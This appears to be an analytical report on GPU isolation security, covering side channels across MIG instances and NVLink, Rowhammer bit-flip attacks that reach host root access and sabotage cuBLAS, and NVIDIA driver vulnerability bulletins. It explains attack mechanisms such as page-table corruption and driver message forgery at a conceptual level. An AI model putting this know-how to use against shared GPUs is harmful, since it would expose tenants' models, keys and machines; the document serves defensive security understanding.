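AI programs rarely issue barriers directly, but an H100 also issues them whenever a program launches work on the GPU, which language models do constantly. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an openly available model, launched about 19,000 GPU programs. The timing of launches differs between models because their layers differ in number and size. From three-second recordings, the spy identified which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%.

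The same timing pattern also reveals the length of an answer. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer one token at a time. Launches come faster during the second phase, so the spy can see when that phase starts and stops. If the spy knows the model, it can convert the phase's duration into a number of tokens. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, it got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

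The length of the prompt is harder to infer because the first phase is so short. The team found it very difficult for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. A spy who can infer the lengths of both the prompt and the answer gets a clue to the kind of task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer is probably a request for a summary.

These results depend on the victim answering one prompt at a time. Services with many users process prompts in batches, so a spy would see a set of answer lengths without knowing which prompt each belongs to. Gu and colleagues respond that large services are less likely to use MIG, which suits light, individual use. That seems reasonable, but it also means the attack is weakest against the services with the most users.

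In the main tests, the spy and victim had the GPU to themselves. Adding one or two other busy tenants cut the covert channel's capacity by 17% to 51%. That test didn't measure how well a spy could still recognise models.

The barrier leak varies between generations of chips. The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but launching a GPU program didn't cause one. The covert channel still worked on these chips, but the attack on language models did not. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, therefore leaks more through barriers than the older chips, although NVIDIA reports that it mitigated the TLB side channel in Hopper. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell chips isolate MIG instances more strongly and weaken the signal, but it gave them no details of any fix for Hopper.

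The finding also raises a question about confidential computing. Without MIG, a protected workload must occupy at least one entire GPU. NVIDIA designed the second generation of MIG, introduced with the H100, so that a protected workload could occupy a single instance. Its H100 white paper lists cache side channels as mitigated, and with MIG that claim depends on the division of the L2 cache.

Gu and colleagues couldn't test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary driver when they wrote, so they didn't break a confidential workload. But the hardware that is supposed to protect such workloads leaked with confidential computing off. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the leak, since the spy measures delays and doesn't need to see the victim's data. Confidential computing disables NVIDIA's profiling tools, which the team used to discover the effect, but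 the attack itself needs only a clock. Until someone tests the combination, NVIDIA's claim about cache attacks is unproven for shared GPUs.

### Page migration on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a 72-core CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. A fast link called NVLink-C2C lets the GPU access host memory directly, but the GPU's own memory is faster. Counters on the GPU therefore track how often it accesses each region of host memory. When a count reaches a threshold, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the frequently used page into GPU memory.

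Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that MIG divides neither the counters nor the driver's handling of these alerts. The whole GPU has only 256 counters. A tenant who uses many regions of host memory can take over a neighbour's counter, restarting the neighbour's count. The neighbour can detect this because its page doesn't move when it should.

A spy could use the counters to tell ten small test programs apart with 94% accuracy. But the researchers had altered those programs to keep their data in host memory so that they would affect the counters. A program that keeps its data in GPU memory would not affect the counters.

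The driver leaks information about a wider range of victims. It handles alerts in stages, and its other work can delay them, so the time a page takes to move shows how busy the driver is. From these delays, the spy identified 25 sample GPU programs and 20 language models, in each case with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy on the language models fell to 72% when a classifier trained on recordings from a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, was tested on a GH200 rented from the cloud company Lambda. This is still far better than guessing, and it better reflects what an attacker could do without access to the victim's own machine.

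The spy could also identify 25 standard CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, although they don't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this to a lock that the driver needs before it can move a page. But they describe the lock as belonging to a single process, so it isn't clear how another tenant's work would delay the spy's page moves. The measurement may well be right even if the explanation is incomplete.

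They also estimated the combined length of the prompt and answer in 20 exchanges with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The exchanges ranged from 23 to 146 tokens, but no prompt was longer than 18, so most of the variation came from the answers. An error of 4.6 tokens is also large compared with prompts that short. The test is good evidence that a spy can estimate the length of an answer, but weak evidence that it can estimate the length of a prompt.

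In these tests, the tenants had separate containers and MIG instances but shared a host driver. The researchers say this is the strongest separation available to tenants on a shared GH200, because NVIDIA's vGPU software doesn't support the GH200's Arm processor. On other machines, vGPU provides separate drivers, but these may not be enough to prevent leakage. The researchers say another 2026 study, *MIGraine*, found leakage through page faults between MIG instances on separate vGPUs.

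### Attacks between linked GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, so servers connect the GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips. A program on one GPU can use NVLink to reserve and read memory on another. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues studied what this access reveals on a DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs.

Tests on linked P100 GPUs showed that when GPU B reads data stored on GPU A, the data goes into A's L2 cache. A spy program on B can therefore allocate memory on A and compete for A's cache without running any code there. MIG doesn't prevent this because it divides resources within a single GPU, and the P100 predates it.

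The spy could tell six common GPU programs apart with 99.9% accuracy. It could also distinguish four versions of a simple neural network, with 64 to 512 units in the middle layer, because larger versions pushed more of the spy's data out of the cache. These tests ran on an otherwise quiet machine. The spy needs permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. Users of one shared server may have that permission, but a cloud customer whose virtual machine has only its own GPUs normally would not.

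Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, measured traffic on the link itself, using a DGX-1 and a Google Cloud machine with V100s. They used transfer times, which increase when someone else is using the link, and NVIDIA's performance counters, which report the total traffic from all users. A 2019 driver update lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters, so the timing results are more widely relevant.

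With timing alone, the spy could tell 18 scientific and deep-learning programs apart on Google's machine with an F1 score of 96.8% when the victim used two GPUs. The score fell to 73.4% when the victim used all eight.

The team then tested whether the leak crosses between virtual machines. The victim had two V100s in one virtual machine, and the spy had two in another. NVLink connected the two pairs, though neither side was using that connection. The spy's counters still rose and fell with the victim's traffic. The victim was using Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw one of 50 animated characters, and the spy identified the character with an F1 score of 88.6%.

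The researchers rented a single four-GPU machine from Google and created both virtual machines inside it, so the experiment didn't test Google's placement of customers and doesn't show that one customer can spy on another. The attack also needs the performance counters, because the spy couldn't cause any contention across the virtual machines. The 2019 restriction may not prevent the attack, since cloud customers can usually choose their driver version and could install an older one. The team tested neither the NVLink generation that came with the A100 nor NVSwitch, which connects GPUs in many newer servers. It is unknown whether the leak exists on current hardware.

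### How fast the covert channels are

The covert channels differ enormously in speed.

| Shared part | Hardware | Rate (kilobits per second) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | A30, between MIG instances | 31.5 | 0.2% |
| PCI Express link | A100, between MIG instances | 6.8 | 3.3% |
| Memory barriers | H100, between MIG instances | 1.57 | Already deducted |
| Page-migration counters | GH200, between MIG instances | 8.5 | 1.5% |
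| Page-migration delays in the driver | GH200, between MIG instances | 8.1 | 4%, and it worked in only about half of runs |
| Another GPU's L2 cache | Two P100s | 31,600 | 1.3% |
| NVLink traffic | Two V100s | 70.6 | 4.8% |

The figure for memory barriers is a channel capacity, which allows for the extra data a sender needs to correct errors. For a raw rate R and an error rate e, the capacity is R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). At the 1.5% error rate of the page-migration counters, H is about 0.11, so their raw rate of 8.5 kilobits per second gives a capacity of about 7.5. Using two groups of counters at once raised the raw rate to 15.5 kilobits per second but also raised the error rate to about 5%, which gives a capacity of about 11. These conversions are approximate because the formula assumes that errors only flip bits, while real channels also lose and repeat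 bits.

The attack on another GPU's cache is about a thousand times faster than the best MIG channel. Each cache lookup takes less than a thousand clock cycles, and the two programs used several parts of the cache in parallel. On the GH200, the receiver has to wait to see whether a page moves to read each bit.

Even the slow channels are fast enough to leak short secrets. The memory-barrier channel would take about a sixth of a second to send a 256-bit encryption key and about 15 seconds to send a page of 3,000 characters. The weights of a large model would take millions of times longer than that page because they are millions of times bigger.

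### Inferring activity and reading memory

No attacker in these six studies read data from another tenant's memory. The attackers learned which program was running, roughly how large a model was, or how long an answer was. Every earlier attack on MIG that Nazaraliyev and colleagues list in their review also used a side channel or a covert channel. The page tables and the division of memory between instances worked as intended throughout.

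The delays depend on when and how often a victim uses a shared component, so they reveal the victim's data only if the data changes what the program does. Some encryption software looks up different table entries depending on the key, and researchers have recovered keys on ordinary processors by timing those lookups. Neural network weights are harder to recover this way because multiplying by them takes about the same time whatever their values are.

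Some GPU programs behave differently with different data. Gu and colleagues found that a program that explores social networks launches work in a pattern that depends on the network's size and shape. Their spy program identified which of five public networks the victim program was analysing, with an F1 score of 98.4%. It was matching against recordings it had made of all five beforehand, so it couldn't have reconstructed an unknown network.

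*PAGE404* proposes a more precise attack, which would estimate to within 5% how many times a victim used a region of memory. This would give much more detail than recognising a program, and might expose software whose memory use depends on a secret. The attacker would still get a count rather than the contents of the memory.

Covert channels carry data across the boundary, but the sender must already be able to read it. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe how malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework could send out the model a user is training. Here MIG fails to stop information from leaving an instance, although it does stop an outsider from reading it directly. This matters most when an operator doesn't trust the program inside the instance.

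### NVIDIA's response to PAGE404

NVIDIA acknowledged the *PAGE404* findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue, because the leakage is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that this overlooks key parts of their threat model (their assumptions about what an attacker can do). Their attack doesn't require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They add that tenants on a machine with several GH200s could still affect each other through the driver.

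The researchers have the better argument on NVLink. Their measurements show that the delays come mainly from the driver's software and only slightly from the link, and the counters are inside the GPU. They give no measurements for machines with several GH200s, so that part of their reply is a prediction.

NVIDIA is right that the leakage is coarse, and the researchers use the same word for most of their results. Whether coarse leakage matters depends on the victim. A company running a well-known public model may not care if a neighbour can identify the model. The leakage matters more for a service that sends medical questions to one model and legal questions to another, because the choice of model reveals something about the user.

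NVIDIA's mention of untrusted tenants may also mean that it doesn't expect strangers to share a GH200. If operators follow that rule, these attacks have few victims. But the rule would mean that MIG on the GH200 isn't a full security boundary between customers, which fits poorly with NVIDIA's description of MIG as a way to partition a GPU "securely". An operator whose customers must not learn even this much about each other would have to give each one a whole GH200.

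## Experiments that flip bits in GPU memory

The attacks on MIG and NVLink let a spy infer what a neighbour was doing, but none of them changed the neighbour's data. Rowhammer is a hardware fault that lets a program alter memory it has no permission to read or write.

A GPU's main memory, like host memory, is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Opening a row makes a little charge leak in the rows beside it. This normally does no harm because the chip regularly refreshes every charge (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation cards). But if a program opens the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can change value. The page tables can't prevent this because the program never accesses the neighbouring row.

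Researchers first reported Rowhammer publicly in 2014, in the memory of ordinary computers. Memory makers then built in a defence that looks for rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers have repeatedly found ways around this defence, but until 2025 nobody had flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. GPU memory refreshes more often than host memory, and its defences are secret.

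Five studies from 2025 and 2026 changed that. In each, the attacker only needs to run ordinary GPU programs, without administrator rights.

### What one flipped bit can do

A bit flip in a random place usually just corrupts some data, but a flip in a page table can send a program to a different physical page. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the GPU's main memory, the same DRAM that holds the tenants' data. Each entry contains the number of a physical page in binary, so flipping one bit of that number changes it by a power of two. If the bit worth 8 flips in an entry for page 5 (0101), the program's address stays the same but now leads to page 13 (1101).

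If page 13 belongs to another tenant, the attacker can now read and change it. If it holds one of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker can rewrite the entries there and reach any page on the GPU, because the hardware still uses those entries to translate addresses.

Each page table entry also records whether its page is in GPU memory or host memory. An attacker who controls the entries can therefore make the GPU try to access host memory, where the IOMMU is the next barrier.

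### GPUHammer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. They found only eight flips in about 30 hours of testing four of the card's 384 memory banks. They used flips like these to corrupt the weights of a machine-learning model on the same GPU, which made it much less accurate. They didn't try to reach host memory, so the IOMMU was not involved.

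A few flips can matter because of how computers store weights. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the number's scale. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. That one number can then outweigh all the others in its layer.

The team ran the attack with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair some errors, and turning it on stopped the attack. It is off by default on GPUs with GDDR6 because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

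### Three attacks on page tables

In April 2026, three more attacks became public, all aimed at page tables. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards in *GDDRHammer*, the largest survey of the five. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 A6000s from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and on none of the eight cards from the newer Ada generation. The A6000s ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, with an average of 1,032. The GPUHammer method averaged only 44 on the same cards, so the first study had greatly underestimated how vulnerable the A6000 is.

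Only about 9% of the flips were in a position that would help an attacker, but an attacker needs just one. After the team found a suitable flip on a card, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

Hu and colleagues report that GDDRHammer gave them read and write access to all of host memory, a point on which press accounts disagreed. They demonstrated this by reading and overwriting a secret belonging to another program on the CPU. To check the result, they had the victim program print the secret's location, which a real attacker would have to find some other way.

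ECC was off in these tests. The paper's equipment list doesn't mention the IOMMU, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states that it was off too. That fits the result, since a working IOMMU would have blocked the GPU from accessing most host memory.

*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reached the same goal by corrupting a page directory, the level of the page table just above the entries that GDDRHammer targeted. The attack caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, and 202 on the A6000, a workstation card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). It ended with a root shell, a command line with full administrator control of the host. It too needed the IOMMU to be off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

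The third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also took over the host from an A6000 with ECC off, but it worked with the IOMMU on.

### Getting past the IOMMU

With the IOMMU on, an attacker needed flaws in NVIDIA's driver as well as a bit flip to reach the host. The IOMMU limited the GPU to the host memory that the driver had set aside for it. Part of that memory carries messages from the GPU's management hardware to the kernel part of the driver. Only privileged parts of the GPU are supposed to write these messages, so the driver used numbers from them without checking their range. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write false messages there. In the attack, a false message made the driver overwrite kernel memory that the GPU couldn't reach itself, which led to root access. The IOMMU worked as intended, but it doesn't control how the driver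 uses data that the GPU is allowed to write.

Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. They also tried this last stage of the attack on an L4 server card and a laptop RTX 3080. Neither card produced bit flips, so they simulated one, and the rest of the attack worked. The driver's flaws therefore don't depend on the type of memory, and an attacker who gained control of a GPU in some other way could use them too. The team assumed the attacker already knew the locations of certain data in the kernel, locations that other side channels can reveal.

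The attack was designed for GPUs attached directly to a host, including hosts that share a GPU between containers. If a whole GPU is passed through to a virtual machine, the attack should give the attacker control of only the guest, where the driver runs. The researchers list the attack's effect under MIG and confidential computing as unknown. The attack doesn't work when several vGPUs take turns on one GPU, because NVIDIA then disables a memory feature that the attack needs.

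### Stolen weights, stolen keys and a sabotaged library

GPUBreach also gave the attacker access to everything in the GPU's memory, and the team tested what that meant for programs sharing the GPU.

The researchers showed they could leak the weights of a language model from a server running it. LeftoverLocals could copy less than 2% of a model, but an attacker who controls the page tables can reach all of it, since the whole model stays in main memory while the server runs.

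Secret keys are harder to steal. The team attacked cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It keeps a private key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds during a key exchange, in which two parties agree on a shared secret. The team recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges. At that rate, an attacker who observed 50 exchanges would have about a 90% chance of recovering at least one key. If the victim makes a new key for each exchange, though, a stolen key exposes only that exchange.

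In the third test, the researchers changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the matrix arithmetic for many AI programs, and measured the effect on five image-recognition models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.68% | 0.12% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.90% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.20% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.28% | 0.10% |

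The paper's introduction describes this as a fall from up to 80% to 0%. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1% when there are 1,000 possible labels, as in the standard version of this test. The models still ran without crashing, and their speed changed by less than 7%.

This kind of sabotage is harder to trace than corrupted weights. An operator can check weights against a clean copy, but this sabotage leaves them unchanged and alters the library's code, which users can't normally inspect once it is in GPU memory. The operator would certainly notice a model that is always wrong. A change that made the model wrong only occasionally would be harder to notice, but the team didn't try to make one.

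### GPUThor and error correction

Operators could defend against the first four attacks simply by turning on ECC. In August 2026, the Toronto group that developed GPUHammer and GPUBreach showed that ECC wasn't always enough.

In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found a much more intense form of hammering and tested it on four Ampere cards with ECC off. The A4000, A4500 and A6000 produced between about 73,000 and 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte, and the A5000 produced about 378,000. The paper reports up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, but that figure compares GPUThor's A5000 result with GPUHammer's A6000 result. On the A6000 alone, the increase was about 7,000-fold. The new rates are close to the worst reported for host memory, about 550,000 per gigabyte.

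ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. The researchers infer from the errors they saw that each block holds 16 bytes of data. If three bits are wrong, the pattern can look like a single error in a different bit. ECC then flips that bit, which was right, and reports no problem.

More flips make ECC much weaker because double errors increase with the square of the flip rate. If n flips land at random among b blocks, about n²/2b pairs will share a block. A gigabyte has about 67 million blocks. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, the formula predicts about 0.000002 pairs per gigabyte, so the flips would almost never cause an error that ECC couldn't correct. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, it predicts about 98 pairs per gigabyte, or 49 in the half gigabyte tested, where the team found 53.

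The researchers then turned ECC on for the A6000. They couldn't do this on the other three cards, which belonged to a cloud provider that doesn't give its customers the option. They hammered four banks on the A6000 for about a day each and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect.

An error of the first kind stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. The errors occurred about once an hour, and a cloud server takes about 0.3 hours to recover, so an attacker could keep the machine unusable roughly 23% of the time. Any tenant able to run GPU programs could disrupt the others without taking over anything.

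The team also gained root access with ECC on, in two ways. The error that ECC missed worked like an ordinary flip, so the researchers could finish the attack with the method from GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors were harder to use because the driver takes only about 10 milliseconds to shut down the programs on the GPU after such an error. A corrupted page-table entry still works until then, but this was long enough to take over the host only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable position.

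For both methods, the attacker first had to spend about four days finding usable flips, but then needed less than two minutes to gain control of GPU and host memory. The researchers assumed the attacker was the only tenant on the card, which makes it easier to predict where data will be in memory. They didn't test whether one tenant can take over another's data while ECC is on.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported root access with ECC on for all four cards. The paper shows this only for the A6000. With ECC off, the A5000 had more double errors than the other three cards combined and was the only card with triple errors. It would probably be easier to attack, but nobody has tested it with ECC on.

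The five attacks differ mainly in which protections were on. The table gives the flip rate for the A6000, the only GPU model on which all five were tested.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Corrupted model weights |
| *GDDRHammer* | A6000 | 1,032 (average of 16 cards) | Off | Off | Read and wrote all host memory |
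| *GeForge* | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Off | Off | Root access to the host |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Root access to the host |
| *GPUThor* | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | On, A6000 only | On for one method, off for the other | Root access to the host |

### How NVIDIA and Google responded

NVIDIA recommended ECC after GPUHammer. Its July 2025 security notice reported the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA gave Hu and colleagues the same advice. When the Toronto team reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

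The team reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until late August at NVIDIA's request. According to OSG (2026), a research-computing group that warned its members about the attack, NVIDIA's new guidance is in Security Notice 5873, and the flaw has no CVE number. Administrators who track flaws by CVE number could miss it.

NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer relies on it alone. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, the other measures are turning on the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted workloads.

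This is reasonable advice. With both ECC and the IOMMU on, the only remaining method in the GPUThor tests needs an error that ECC doesn't detect, and the team found one such error in four banks. Searching all 384 banks of an A6000 at a day per bank would take more than a year, though an attacker might find one early. Someone monitoring the card would also have a good chance of noticing the many corrected errors during the search. But Lin and colleagues warn that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and errors that ECC misses don't trigger the GPU's repair system.

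Some customers can't follow the advice. The Toronto researchers found two providers that rented out A6000s or A4000s with ECC off by default, in addition to the one that didn't let them turn it on. Restricting untrusted workloads is also difficult for a company whose business is running other people's code.

The researchers also reported GPUBreach to Google, AWS and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward, a small sum for an attack that can take over a server. The amount may reflect how little the attack affected Google's own cloud, since the team had shown real bit flips only on a workstation card.

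### Workstation cards and data-centre chips

Every card that produced bit flips in these studies was an Ampere card with GDDR6 memory. Most GPUs that run large AI models instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The A100 uses HBM2, and the H100 uses HBM3.

GPUThor also tested its attack on several other GPUs rented from cloud providers, using one gigabyte of memory on each. No bits flipped on the A30, the only one with HBM (HBM2). There were also no flips on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 and several workstation cards from the Ada generation, which have GDDR6 or a variant called GDDR6X. This is good news for customers who rent fractions of a GPU from the largest clouds, because Microsoft divides up A10s and AWS divides up L4s.

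These results don't prove that the cards are safe. GPUHammer found eight flips on an A6000, and a year later GPUThor found more than 14,000 per bank on the same model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the other cards may have different defences, which a more sophisticated attack could overcome, or may not be vulnerable at all, but their tests can't distinguish between the two.

*GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, states that the A100 and H100 are not currently affected. It says this is probably because their memory chips have built-in ECC, which would hide single flips. If so, bits may already be flipping unnoticed in these chips, and an attack that flips several at once could get past the ECC. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune by design.

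The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which makes it harder for one tenant to crash the others. This wouldn't help against an error that ECC misses.

According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice lists the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected, although the public attacks have worked only on Ampere. The 2026 studies report no bit flips in the HBM of any GPU, but the A30 results are weak evidence about the H100 and its successors, which use later versions of HBM. The RTX PRO 6000, which Google and Microsoft have chosen for their new fractional machines, uses a newer memory called GDDR7, and the GDDRHammer and GPUThor teams did not test it.

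## The public record of GPU driver vulnerabilities

GPUBreach needed both a flipped bit and flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over a host whose IOMMU was on. Attackers can exploit many other driver flaws without flipping any bits, just by running a program that sends the driver a request its programmers didn't foresee. Because part of the driver runs in the operating system's kernel, a mistake there can give the program full control of the machine.

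Driver flaws are also far more common than new hardware attacks. Several times a year, NVIDIA publishes a security bulletin listing the driver flaws it has fixed. The bulletin of 30 September 2026 contained 114.

### What a program can ask the driver to do

On Linux, programs access a GPU through special files called device files. A program opens one and sends requests through it, for example to allocate GPU memory or make memory available at a certain address. NVIDIA designed these requests for its own libraries, which send them in a sensible order with sensible values. But Bastide (2025), of the security company Quarkslab, points out that a program can bypass the libraries and send requests directly, using the definitions NVIDIA publishes with its driver. Users without special privileges can send most of these requests.

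The driver therefore has to check every value in every request as if an attacker had chosen it. An operator can't just block the requests, because tenants need to send them to use the GPU.

### Common kinds of flaw

A use-after-free flaw occurs when the driver frees a piece of memory but keeps its address and uses it again later. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly data that the attacker chose. The most severe flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned that it could let an attacker gain higher privileges and run code through the Linux driver.

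In an out-of-bounds access, the driver reads or writes outside the area of memory meant for a task, often because it used a length or position from the program without checking it. This can reveal or corrupt someone else's data.

A missing or faulty permission check lets a program carry out a valid operation that it isn't authorized to perform. AWS lists one such flaw, *CVE-2026-24194* (2026), where a user could make part of the Linux driver handle permissions wrongly. MITRE's entry for *CVE-2026-24190* in the official catalogue of flaws describes a similar result, where a user could gain improper access to GPU resources.

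Permission errors threaten GPU memory isolation most directly, because the driver writes the page tables. If the driver wrongly grants tenant A access to tenant B's page, the hardware will allow the access. Permission errors are also harder to prevent in general. Programming languages such as Rust automatically rule out most use-after-free and out-of-bounds errors, but in any language the programmer must still specify which tenant should have access to which memory.

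### The bulletin of 30 September 2026

The September bulletin covers two products. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 98 flaws in the display driver, NVIDIA's name for its ordinary GPU driver, even on servers with no display. NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium. The flaws include all three kinds described above, and some are in the GPU's firmware.

The other 16 flaws are in the vGPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives totals of 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws for the whole bulletin, so the vGPU flaws must be 13 high, two medium and one critical.

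The critical one, CVE-2026-47574, is in the vGPU manager for Linux and scores 9.9 out of 10. The manager serves several virtual machines from the host, so a serious flaw in it could undermine the separation between a cloud's customers. HardverFokusz.hu doesn't explain what kind of mistake it was. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in which a "malicious guest" could make the manager use an address that had never been set, which might let the guest run its own code.

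Customers can't patch the vGPU manager because it belongs to the cloud provider, and they usually can't check whether the provider has patched it. A customer with a whole GPU in passthrough mode isn't exposed to flaws in the manager, because passthrough doesn't use it.

### How earlier bulletins compare

The September total is far higher than any of the earlier ones in this table.

| Bulletin | Flaws | What the number covers |
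|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 8 | Display driver and vGPU software |
| January 2025 | At least 3 | Display-driver flaws that affect Dell PCs |
| July 2025 | At least 7 | Display-driver flaws that affect Dell PCs |
| October 2025 | At least 7 | Display driver and vGPU software |
| January 2026 | At least 3 | Display driver only |
| May 2026 | 14 | Display driver, vGPU and cloud gaming software |
| September 2026 | 114 | Display driver and vGPU software |

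The best totals to compare with September's are those for October 2024, from Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2024), and May 2026, from TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. By this measure, the number of flaws rose about fourteenfold in the two years after October 2024 and eightfold in the four months after May 2026.

The other figures are minimums. Those for early and mid-2025 come from Dell's notices to owners of its PCs, *DSA-2025-030* (2025) and *DSA-2025-241* (2025), which omit flaws that don't affect those machines. A copy of the October 2025 bulletin lists six flaws but omits a use-after-free that Quarkslab says NVIDIA fixed in the same update. The January 2026 figure, from heise online's *Nvidia Security Vulnerabilities*, excludes flaws in the vGPU and audio software.

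Even a complete count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of the risk to a particular server. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates* counted eight flaws in October 2024, while GamingOnLinux (2024) counted six. GamingOnLinux left out the vGPU software, which probably explains the difference. Only one of the six affected the Linux driver, and an attacker needed existing privileges to exploit it, so an operator running containers on Linux faced much less risk than the headlines suggested.

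One of the seven flaws in Dell's July 2025 list was in the program that installs the driver on Windows, not in the driver itself, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23276* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The September 2026 total of 114 also combines Windows and Linux flaws, so fewer than 114 apply to a Linux server.

Operators of shared machines have to search these lists for the entries that apply to their systems. When NVIDIA published its May 2026 fixes, the research-computing group OSG identified the flaws in the Linux driver as the most relevant. The fixes also covered two NVIDIA programs for running AI models.

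### A permission error in December 2026

On 7 December 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65152, a faulty permission check in its Linux driver, with a severity score of 8.8. According to *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026), an attacker without administrator rights could use it to change memory shared with the host that should be read-only. The attacker needs access only to the GPU's device files, which every container with a GPU has. NVIDIA warns that the attacker might run code, gain higher privileges, or read and alter data.

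NVIDIA credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. Schock sees the greatest danger on multi-user servers that run GPU containers and cloud workstations. The risk is lower for a person who runs only trusted programs on a home computer.

The flaw also affects the NVIDIA driver that runs inside virtual machines with a vGPU. A company that rents a vGPU has to update this driver itself, but only the provider can fix the vGPU manager.

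Schock explains that after the update is installed, the old driver stays in use until an administrator restarts the machine or reloads the driver. On a busy shared server, either step means stopping every job that uses the GPU, so operators have a reason to wait for a quieter time.

Customers also have to wait for the update to reach them. CVE-2026-24194, the permission flaw, became public on 26 May 2026, and AWS released corrected driver packages for Amazon Linux, its own Linux distribution, on 8 June. Customers who relied on those packages waited 13 days for the fix.

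### GreenSection

Researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker privately and publish the details after a fix is available. On 7 September, Paganini (2026) reported in *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* that someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse had released a proof of concept for GreenSection, a memory-corruption flaw in NVIDIA software, without waiting for a fix. A proof of concept is a program that demonstrates a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that becomes public, or that attackers start using, before the maker has a fix.

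NVIDIA's large bulletin followed 23 days later. HardverFokusz.hu's summary of it doesn't mention GreenSection, so it's unclear whether that update contained the fix. Until a fix arrives, an operator can do little about a driver flaw except keep untrusted programs off the GPU or move them to a separate machine.

### What Quarkslab found

In 2022, NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run in the kernel. Since 2024 it has recommended this open version for consumer and server GPUs. Outsiders can therefore examine much of the code that a tenant's requests reach, although the libraries that normally send those requests are still closed source.

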